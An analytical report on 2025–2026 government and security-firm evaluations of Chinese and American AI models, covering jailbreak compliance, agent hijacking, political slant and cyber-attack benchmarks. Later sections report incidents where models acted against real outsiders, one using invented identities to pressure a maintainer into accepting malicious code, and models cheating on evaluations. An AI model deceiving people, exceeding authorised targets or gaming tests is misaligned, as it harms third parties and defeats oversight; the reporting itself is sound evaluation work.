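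Such rates depend heavily on the attack and the task that testers choose. A single fixed attack may happen to work better on one model than on another. To address this, by 2026 CAISI was trying 31 publicly known attacks on each model. It selected the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and then measured it on another set.

### Jailbreak requests

When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong also reports a very large gap, with ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek's models and 5–12% for the American ones. The two accounts may draw on slightly different measures, since R1-0528's 94% falls just below Ticong's range for DeepSeek.

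This ratio is also about 12, but here the rates are public. The difference of 86 percentage points is too large for any plausible objection about sample size or borderline answers to erase. Given the same jailbreak, R1-0528 would refuse about 6% of the time and the American models about 92%.

It is less clear how much harm the 94% represents, because a model can comply without giving useful help. The figures in the 2025 press release count responses without measuring their detail. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI scored relevant detail separately from compliance and found that jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed.

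### Party narratives

CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted the answers that contained inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did.

The absolute rates are low. According to Ticong, V3.1 echoed such narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. An English-speaking user would have noticed little difference in this respect between V3.1 and an American model.

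| Measure | DeepSeek | American models | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to jailbreak requests | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | about 12 | 86 |
| Phishing emails sent after hijacking | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | undefined | 48 |
| Party narratives, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | 4 to 6 | 9 to 10 |
| Party narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% | 1.7 to 2.5 | 2 to 3 |

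The ratio for jailbreaks is two or three times the ratio for narratives in Chinese, but the jailbreak gap in percentage points is about nine times the gap for narratives. A reader who saw only "12 times" and "four times" would probably think the political finding was much closer in size to the security finding than it is.

CAISI's next evaluation, in December 2025, found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. These percentages are not directly comparable with V3.1's because CAISI had enlarged the set of questions. With both models, people writing in Chinese encountered far more of the slant than American customers writing in English.

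### Downloads

NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. CryptoRank reported that this figure refers to Hugging Face, the largest such platform, and that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models rose 135%.

DeepSeek became famous with R1 that January, so the count starts from a low base and its growth is a poor measure of how many people use a model. The number of downloads is only slightly better, because one company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it, and an automated system may download the same files every day.

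CAISI's later page on Kimi K2 Thinking allows a more direct comparison. A month after its release, Kimi had 10% as many downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss had at the same age, so gpt-oss had at least roughly twice as many first-month downloads as R1. This fits CAISI's statement that DeepSeek lagged in adoption, though the press release gives more prominence to DeepSeek's rapid growth.

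### Comparison with gpt-oss

Unlike GPT-5 and Opus 4, DeepSeek's models were Chinese and open-weight, and R1 was also months older. Comparing them with gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, helps to separate the effects of these differences.

V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the table, and gpt-oss won both hacking tests. Some of the margins are small. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, and V3.1's lead there amounts to less than two problems. Its 12.2-point lead in software engineering is more substantial. The claim that DeepSeek trailed "U.S. models" therefore holds for the best closed models but not for gpt-oss, the American model that someone choosing an open-weight model would have considered.

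A model's age made a large difference to its ability. DeepSeek's score more than doubled on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified between R1 in January and V3.1 in August. But V3.1 came out in the same month as GPT-5 and still trailed it on every benchmark in the table, so age cannot explain the whole gap. Security did not improve steadily, since CAISI rated the May model the most secure of the three, ahead of the newer V3.1.

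How to interpret the jailbreak comparison depends on whether gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, was one of the "U.S. reference models" behind the 8% figure, which NIST's press release does not specify. If it was, it resisted the technique nearly as well as the closed models, so open weights do not explain DeepSeek's 94%. If the 8% came only from closed models, the filters around those services could explain the gap as much as anything DeepSeek did.

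CAISI's 2026 results for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, provide better evidence. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and it refused most requests in a test of plainly malicious hacking queries, with or without a public jailbreak. A model can therefore be Chinese and open-weight without having results like DeepSeek's. The most likely explanation for DeepSeek's results is that the company put less effort into training its models to resist misuse, which is a criticism of one company's choices.

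CAISI noted that users can remove the refusals of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, even if it performs well on prompts. The same is true of gpt-oss.

### Criticisms of the method

Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* is the most sweeping critique. It calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" and says it was meant to protect American companies from free competition. Hartford has a stake in the argument because he publishes open models with their refusals removed, but several of his points concern method and can be judged apart from his motives.

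Hartford emphasised that CAISI had no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data in DeepSeek's weights. He accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running the weights on one's own computer, which sends nothing to DeepSeek. The distinction is sound, and NIST's press release does not explain it. However, NIST did not allege a backdoor in any of its key findings. The vulnerability to jailbreaking and hijacking is in the model itself, so it remains when a company runs the model locally. Hartford suggested that readers monitor their network to see that the model sends nothing, but a hijacked agent with access to email can send a password to an attacker wherever its weights are stored.

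In a letter published two months before the evaluation (U.S. Senate, 2025), lawmakers asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to look for backdoors in Chinese open-source models and to report any cases in which the models had passed American data to the Chinese military. NIST's key findings address neither question. CAISI's results are not evidence that DeepSeek's weights contain a backdoor, though one could still exist, since ordinary tests could miss a backdoor that only a rare phrase activates.

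Hartford also objected to "secret benchmarks" that outsiders cannot reproduce. There is a good technical reason to keep tests secret, because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on the answers to a public test. CAISI's 2026 results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with this concern. The model was 5 points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. But the two tests involve different skills, so the larger gap on the private test is only suggestive evidence.

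His objection is stronger for the security tests than for the ability tests. Other laboratories can check CAISI's SWE-bench Verified score by running the benchmark on DeepSeek's downloadable weights. By 2026, CAISI's tests of hijacking and malicious requests were private, so outsiders could write similar tests but not repeat the same ones. CAISI could answer much of the criticism by giving its private tests to a neutral laboratory under a confidentiality agreement.

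Hartford was wrong to write that CAISI made no comparison with other open models, because CAISI tested gpt-oss. He himself calls that model "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but offers no test results. He is right that one American open-weight model is a small sample, and adding Meta's Llama and France's Mistral would have shown whether weak safeguards were common among open models. His complaint that CAISI left out early American models such as GPT-3 is less persuasive, because nobody choosing a model in 2025 was considering GPT-3.

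On politics, Hartford argued that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese views, and that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. Without that second test, CAISI's results support the finding that DeepSeek's models repeat party narratives more often, which Hartford accepts, but not that they are more politically slanted overall. The firm Winsome Marketing complained that CAISI did not specify which narratives it had tested or how it judged accuracy. CAISI's later pages direct readers to a section of the full report for the method. Deciding what counts as "misleading" still requires political judgement, and here a US government agency judged a rival government's claims.

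Hartford's remark that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" misstates the finding, since CAISI compared the cost of reaching similar performance.

### How the Commerce Department presented the results

The full report was more cautious than its publicity. According to the news site MeriTalk, CAISI called its results preliminary and warned that including a model "does not imply recommendation or endorsement". CAISI also said it was not judging any model superior to another.

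In a statement near the top of the press release, Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In a social media post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he warned against "allowing our adversaries to control AI".

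The term "adversary AI" comes from Lutnick's statement and appears again in the press release's description of CAISI's duties, but not in the key findings. SCMP nevertheless attributed the term to the report and wrote that "Chinese models" lagged behind American ones, although CAISI had evaluated only DeepSeek's.

Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI is broader still, since CAISI tested one company from one country and the term also covers French and Canadian models. His claim about control is also doubtful for downloaded weights, because DeepSeek cannot alter or switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computer. The evidence would have supported a more modest warning that businesses should not let an agent running on these DeepSeek models handle email or passwords without strong protections of their own.

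The summary at the top of the press release combines results from different American models when it states that DeepSeek's models "lag behind U.S. models in performance, cost, security and adoption". The strongest American scores in CAISI's table came from GPT-5 and Opus 4, while the cost advantage came from GPT-5 mini. Each comparison is legitimate, but the summary reads as though the same models won on all four measures, and a customer could not necessarily get all four advantages in one product.

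At least one of CAISI's choices favored DeepSeek. For both headline security figures, CAISI used R1-0528, the most secure of the company's three models. Either of the others would presumably have made DeepSeek look worse.

An equally accurate press release could have reported that DeepSeek's best model beat OpenAI's open-weight model on most tests of ability but was dangerously easy to misuse. NIST chose a version that flattered American industry, and Lutnick, whose department is responsible for promoting that industry, added the claim of American dominance. This publicity is the best support for the Chinese complaint about American motives, but it does not affect the measurements of jailbreaking and hijacking.

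### Later evaluations of Chinese models

The models in the 2025 evaluation are now out of date, and nobody should use its figures to describe DeepSeek's current products. CAISI has since published general evaluations of three newer Chinese models:

| Model and date of publication | Main finding on ability | Security and safeguards | Political narratives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at release, behind leading American models | Not reported | Heavy censorship in Chinese, little in English | Not reported |
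| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Not reported | Not reported | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at release | Mixed | Not reported | Not reported |

The tone changed markedly in the three publications, none of which carries a statement from Lutnick or calls the models "adversary AI". CAISI said that Kimi K2 Thinking improved on the best earlier open-weight models and that GLM-5.2 probably led other open-weight models. The GLM-5.2 report also presents the developer's claims beside CAISI's results.

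CAISI (2026) reversed the finding on cost in its evaluation of V4 Pro. The model ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark, and CAISI called it more cost-efficient than other models of similar ability. An agency determined to make Chinese AI look bad could have left this out.

CAISI also explained more of its method. It estimated how far V4 Pro lagged using item response theory, a technique for scoring school examinations. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then rescaled the scores so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, which means that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of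 tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance. To express the lag in months, CAISI looked for when an American model had reached a level similar to V4 Pro's. It matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

The estimated lag depends on which tasks are included. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro appeared roughly equal to American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes deliberate selection less likely. It gave five fields equal weight, so abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on the only benchmark, counted as much as mathematics, where V4 Pro was slightly ahead on all three benchmarks. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics would reasonably estimate a shorter lag.

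The GLM-5.2 assessment discloses the most about its test conditions. CAISI tested the American models' security with the companies' filters on, as the public would use them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as they would run on a customer's own computers. The results therefore compare products, not the developers' training. For the ability tests, CAISI switched the American filters off. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

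GLM-5.2 resisted both hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but it answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did. It refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build a working software exploit without stating a malicious purpose. There were only 30 malicious requests, so a single answer could change the compliance rate by more than three percentage points.

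## British and American government tests in 2026

On 23 July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint test of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had launched a week earlier. K3 did much worse than the best American models but better than GLM-5.2, the subject of a CAISI assessment released six days before the joint test. The comparison of ability was reasonably fair because the institutes ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, but they did not name those models or compare their safeguards with K3's. In 2026 UK AISI also reported serious misbehaviour by new Anthropic and OpenAI models, while CAISI does not appear to have published any report devoted mainly to an American model.

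### The joint test of Kimi K3

The institutes used two tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, or code that takes advantage of the flaw. The benchmark has 41 tasks, and models earn credit for intermediate stages. At the highest stage, the exploit gives an attacker control of the target.

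In the other test, a model tries to get through The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The route has 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place and GLM-5.2's result at the highest stage. The other figures come from NIST.

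| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks on which the model reached the highest stage | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the entire simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. NIST concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. The simulation has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately built in an attack route, so it is a poor guide to how K3 would perform against a well-defended company.

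The steps also require different amounts of work, so K3's average being 60% of the American average does not mean it is 60% as good at hacking. When UK AISI ran GLM-5.2 through the same network for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the model kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

NIST called the results preliminary. The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and Moonshot had not yet released the weights. UK AISI had announced earlier that month that it would test K3 the same way as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro once the weights were out. Moonshot has since released them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but AISI's list of posts up to 26 October includes no follow-up.

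### One success in ten attempts

K3's single success proves that it can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 10% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 40% would succeed at most once about 5% of the time. The standard 95% confidence interval for one success in ten attempts is 0.3% to about 45%.

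The American results are uncertain too. NIST reports that in earlier tests the two most reliable models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The 95% interval for six successes runs from 26% to 88%, which overlaps with K3's interval. If two equally able models had seven successes in 20 attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about 6% of the time.

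The number of completed attacks is therefore only moderate evidence that K3 is weaker than the best models, and no evidence that it is weaker than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice in ten attempts. The ExploitBench results are much stronger evidence, because chance could hardly explain the difference between completing 0 and 20 of 41 tasks.

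A low success rate also matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. An attacker with a 10% chance on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert someone.

### CAISI's cyber time series

CAISI also placed K3 on a chart that tracks the hacking ability of American and Chinese models since early 2025. The chart uses the same scale as CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, but it counts only cyber tasks. Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure, so the practical effect of such a lead depends on how hard the task is:

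| Weaker model's chance of solving a task | Chance for a model 400 points higher |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

With a 400-point lead, the stronger model has ten-to-one odds, or a 91% chance, of solving a task that the weaker model has an even chance of solving. On easy tasks, the two perform almost identically. The stronger model solves roughly ten times as many tasks only when the tasks are nearly impossible for the weaker one.

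As a rough illustration, the ExploitBench scores can be converted to the same scale. A score of 76.2% is odds of about 3.2 to 1, and 32.2% is about 0.47 to 1. The American odds are 6.7 times as high, a lead of about 330 points. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is only about 70 points. CAISI did not make these estimates, which treat partial credit as if it were a success rate on equally hard tasks.

K3's position on the chart is the least certain. NIST explains that CAISI estimated it from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores came from more tasks covering more kinds of hacking. A model scored only on ExploitBench would appear too low if it was bad at browser exploits but good at other hacking. K3's attempts at the network attack did not count towards its score.

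The Decoder reports that both countries' trend lines rise, with the Chinese line below the American one throughout. In an earlier article, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the outlet objected to CAISI's chart of general ability. It said the chart showed a widening gap, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. It added that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

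The disagreement may come largely from the choice of scale. CAISI's text on DeepSeek V4 Pro reports a roughly steady lag in months and does not mention a widening gap. If American models gain 20 points a month and Chinese models follow eight months behind, the gap is 160 points. If both then progress twice as fast, the gap grows to 320 points, although the lag is still eight months. The two charts also use different benchmarks, so the mismatch is not good evidence that CAISI manipulated its chart.

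British results give some support to CAISI's measurements. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, and AISI reached the same conclusion with its own 70 tasks, giving each model five attempts at each. The two models performed similarly at all four levels of difficulty. The institutes work closely together, so a sceptic in Beijing would not accept AISI as a neutral check, but two different sets of tasks are unlikely to contain the same accidental error.

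The American score in the K3 report was soon outdated. In September, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that a new model scored 100% on ExploitBench. If the company's own figure is right, the benchmark can no longer measure further American progress.

### Fairness of the comparison

Switching off the American models' filters was the right choice for a capability test, because otherwise their scores would have partly measured what the companies block. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so its low scores reflect a lack of ability rather than refusals.

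The published scores exaggerate what an ordinary customer can do with the American products, because the public versions have the filters on. A criminal could conceivably get more help from K3 than from a much stronger model that blocks most hacking requests, but the institutes did not measure this.

They also did not compare safeguards. NIST reported that K3's safeguards "allow assistance with agentic cyber exploit development", but it gave no refusal rate for K3 and no result for the American models with filters on. The test therefore provides no evidence that the American filters would have blocked the same requests. That is plausible, and readers may assume it after learning that the Chinese model is both less capable and poorly guarded. CAISI had compared safeguards directly in its GLM-5.2 assessment, so it knew how to do so.

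Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post article *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, pointed out that the institutes did not name the American models, describing them only in phrases such as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Readers cannot tell from the text how many models went into the average of 76.2% or whether a customer could buy them, nor can they compare the scores with those the developers publish. If the average included a model that its developer offered only to selected partners, the comparison would fairly measure each country's best work but not the products on sale.

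The K3 report names both Chinese models but no American one. UK AISI has withheld names before, in a May 2024 report unrelated to China, but there it identified all five models only by colours. Both institutes named American models in other work in 2026. CAISI named GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and UK AISI named every American model in its July comparison. Neither institute has explained the anonymity in the K3 report, but the most likely reason is that a company had not agreed to the publication of scores from an unfiltered model.

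UK AISI said its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not tuned its setup to get their best performance. The same may be true of K3, which the institutes had for only a week.

The same token limit also costs different amounts with different models. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts would not help if the model always got stuck at the same step, but if it occasionally succeeded, it would be much more useful than its success rate suggests.

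Two days before the K3 report, UK AISI announced that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. NIST does not mention a check for cheating in its account of the K3 test. ExploitBench is public, so models may also have seen information about its vulnerabilities in training. Cheating or prior exposure could have raised the American models' scores, K3's or both, but they are unlikely to account for a difference of 44 percentage points.

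A Chinese critic could reasonably complain that any score would count against K3, either as a sign that it was behind or as a sign that it was a threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on social media that K3's low score showed continuing American leadership. However, American models are judged the same way. UK AISI wrote that the high scores of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April had prompted international warnings about cyber-attacks.

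The finding that K3 was far behind American models also weakened one argument for restrictions. Shen wrote that it challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open-source AI. The result suggests that the two governments were not trying to present K3 as a menace.

The Decoder suggested that the result supported the American accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have had few good examples of hacking to learn from and might be weak at it while doing well elsewhere. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had done little training on hacking.

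### UK AISI's reports on American models

UK AISI published more about American models than about Chinese ones in 2026. In the spring it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7, Digital Watch reported. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, which no model had finished before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

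The most damaging findings were about actions American models took without being asked. In late July, UK AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters turned off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

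In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly without specific prompting.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from that one run. These rates apply only to unusual conditions. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs were also not fully independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier one had left behind.

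The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs. UK AISI did not name them in its summary, so it is unclear whether any were Chinese. An average of about nine runs each is also too few to show that they were safer.

UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved and had no live monitoring designed for the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester made a similar disclosure the same day. In October, UK AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

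OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and called it "our most aligned model". The company had tested whether models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. It reported that Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI and AISI used different tests, so both results may be accurate, but a customer who had seen only OpenAI's would have thought Astra much better behaved than its predecessor. Gooding also reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers had found gaps in how well others could monitor the model.

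These reports are hard to reconcile with the idea that Western government testers exist to discredit Chinese AI. UK AISI described an Anthropic model deceiving real people. Less than four weeks after OpenAI launched its flagship model, UK AISI also contradicted the impression the company had given of it. It has published nothing as alarming about a Chinese model.

### Publications by country

The table lists the reports each institute published in 2026, up to late October, with a named model as a main subject. It leaves out reports in which models appear only for comparison.

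| Institute | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview (April and May); GPT-5.5 (spring); Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (August, with a further study of Mythos 5 in October); GPT-6 Astra (September) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (July); Kimi K3 (July, with CAISI) |
| CAISI | None found | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May); GLM-5.2 (July); Kimi K3 (July, with UK AISI) |

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published reports on American models. It tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart and released the results in November and December 2024. No similar report has been found from the period since Lutnick renamed the institute. NIST's news list to June 2026 shows none, but the list is incomplete, so CAISI may have published one that the list omits. CAISI's research blog also discusses weaknesses that affect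 models in general, such as how they cheat in tests of agents.

American models appear throughout CAISI's reports on Chinese models, and the comparisons don't always favor them. On a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%. (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the challenges.) These scores suggest that GPT-5.5 would be the more dangerous of the two for AI-assisted hacking if its safeguards failed. But CAISI presented them as evidence of how far DeepSeek lagged, and it has not examined the danger from GPT-5.5 in a separate report.

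UK AISI's 2026 reports on Chinese models also leave a gap, as they cover only hacking ability, with brief remarks on refusals. The institute has not published a test of whether K3 or GLM-5.2 would attack outsiders without being asked. Someone who read only its reports might think that only American models do this, when the institute may not have looked for it in Chinese ones.

### Voluntary agreements with developers

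The institutes can test an open-weight model after release without the developer's permission, but they need the company's cooperation to test an American model before release or with its filters off. NIST lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among CAISI's duties, and AISI wrote that it could switch off companies' filters because it was a trusted testing partner. A company that disliked a published report could presumably refuse access the next time. An institute might therefore publish more freely about Chinese models than about American ones, even if it had no wish to harm China.

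The British reports show that this pressure need not prevent publication. UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, and it has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft since December 2025. It still named Anthropic and OpenAI when their models misbehaved, and said it would continue to investigate the incident with both companies. OpenAI also included separate sections on UK AISI's alignment and monitoring findings in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so a company may accept outside criticism when it can publish that criticism alongside its own results.

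CAISI's duties better explain part of the difference. It must assess the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, but it must look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence only in adversaries' systems. An institute that followed these instructions faithfully would publish more about the flaws of Chinese models, however flawed American models were.

CAISI's duties include assessing the capabilities of American models, so the instructions do not explain why it has published no separate report on one. The administration reportedly gave an order in June 2026 to stop publishing on leading models' capabilities, which could explain the lack of such a report since then. If so, CAISI still went on to publish about GLM-5.2 and K3 but released nothing separate about their American rivals, which would clearly be selective publication. But the gap began well before June,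 and CAISI may have been sending its findings on American models privately to the developers or to other federal agencies.

Whatever CAISI's reasons for choosing what to publish, the Chinese side could make a stronger case for bias from those choices than from any of CAISI's measurements. CAISI could weaken that case by publishing a report on an American model that covers hijacking, jailbreaks and unsanctioned actions in as much detail as its assessment of GLM-5.2.

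## Tests by security companies and independent researchers

Security companies, AI developers and academics have tested Chinese models since early 2025, and their results are more mixed than those of the government institutes. Cisco found that DeepSeek R1 complied with every harmful request in its sample, but an American model did almost as badly. CrowdStrike and two later testers found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions customers or places that Beijing considers sensitive, though none of them proved that this was intentional. In November 2026 an Israeli company found that a DeepSeek model beat several American ones at finding security flaws. Many of these testers sell products or services that their results help to promote.

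Comparing one Chinese product with one American product shows only that the two differ. To attribute the difference to national origin, a tester needs several models from each country, of similar age, size and openness. To find a cause, the tester has to change one thing, such as a word in the prompt, and keep everything else the same. Intent is harder to establish, because a developer's carelessness can produce the same behaviour as a deliberate choice.

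### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

Cisco, the American network equipment maker, published *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* on 31 January 2025, less than two weeks after R1's release. Its researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, drew 50 harmful prompts at random from the public benchmark HarmBench, applied an automated jailbreak method and counted how often each model complied.

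| Model | Developer | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% |

R1's score differs from Llama's by two prompts out of 50, which could easily be chance, while the American models differ from one another by up to 70 percentage points. In this sample, knowing which company made a model was far more useful for predicting its score than knowing its country. R1 and Llama are also the only open-weight models in the table, so the test cannot separate the effect of open release from that of nationality.

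CAISI's later figure of 94% for an updated R1 is consistent with Cisco's result for DeepSeek. CAISI's figure of 8% for American models is much lower than any in Cisco's table, probably in part because CAISI tested newer models.

In November 2025 Cisco tested eight open-weight models from China, the United States and France for its paper *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, using attacks that ran over several turns of conversation. The attacks succeeded most often against Large-2, from the French company Mistral (about 93%), and least often against Google's Gemma 3 (about 26%).

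### Political wording and insecure code

In *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike examined whether politically sensitive words make DeepSeek-R1 write worse code. CrowdStrike ran the open-weight model itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the answers. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variations in context, such as who the customer was, and ran each combination five times.

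R1's code was vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive words and 27.2% when it mentioned Tibet. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, repeats these figures and adds the example of a web app for a Uyghur community centre that R1 built without any login. R1 also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while the Western models that CrowdStrike tested almost always complied.

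The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%. With 250 answers for each wording, that is about 20 extra flawed programs. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance alone would produce a rise that large in about one of every 70 comparisons, and CrowdStrike's design allowed about 120 such comparisons. A consistent rise across many sensitive wordings would be better evidence than one large example.

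CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the party line might have given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. It did not accuse DeepSeek of training the model to sabotage code. Alternatively, any unusual detail might distract a model. Testers could check this by adding equally odd but politically neutral details.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment exactly. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American government contractor, came closest, with more than 2,800 trials in May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), the company gave four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 coding tasks from users who appeared to work for an American defence contractor, a Chinese entity or a Russian defence contractor. In one test, the models built the same administrative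 software for an unspecified user and for a US government agency.

| Model | Code for the US government user | Refusals on topics sensitive in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | About 130% more flaws | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Smaller increase in flaws | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Smaller increase in flaws | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Did not share the pattern; fewest flaws overall | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | More secure | 2% |

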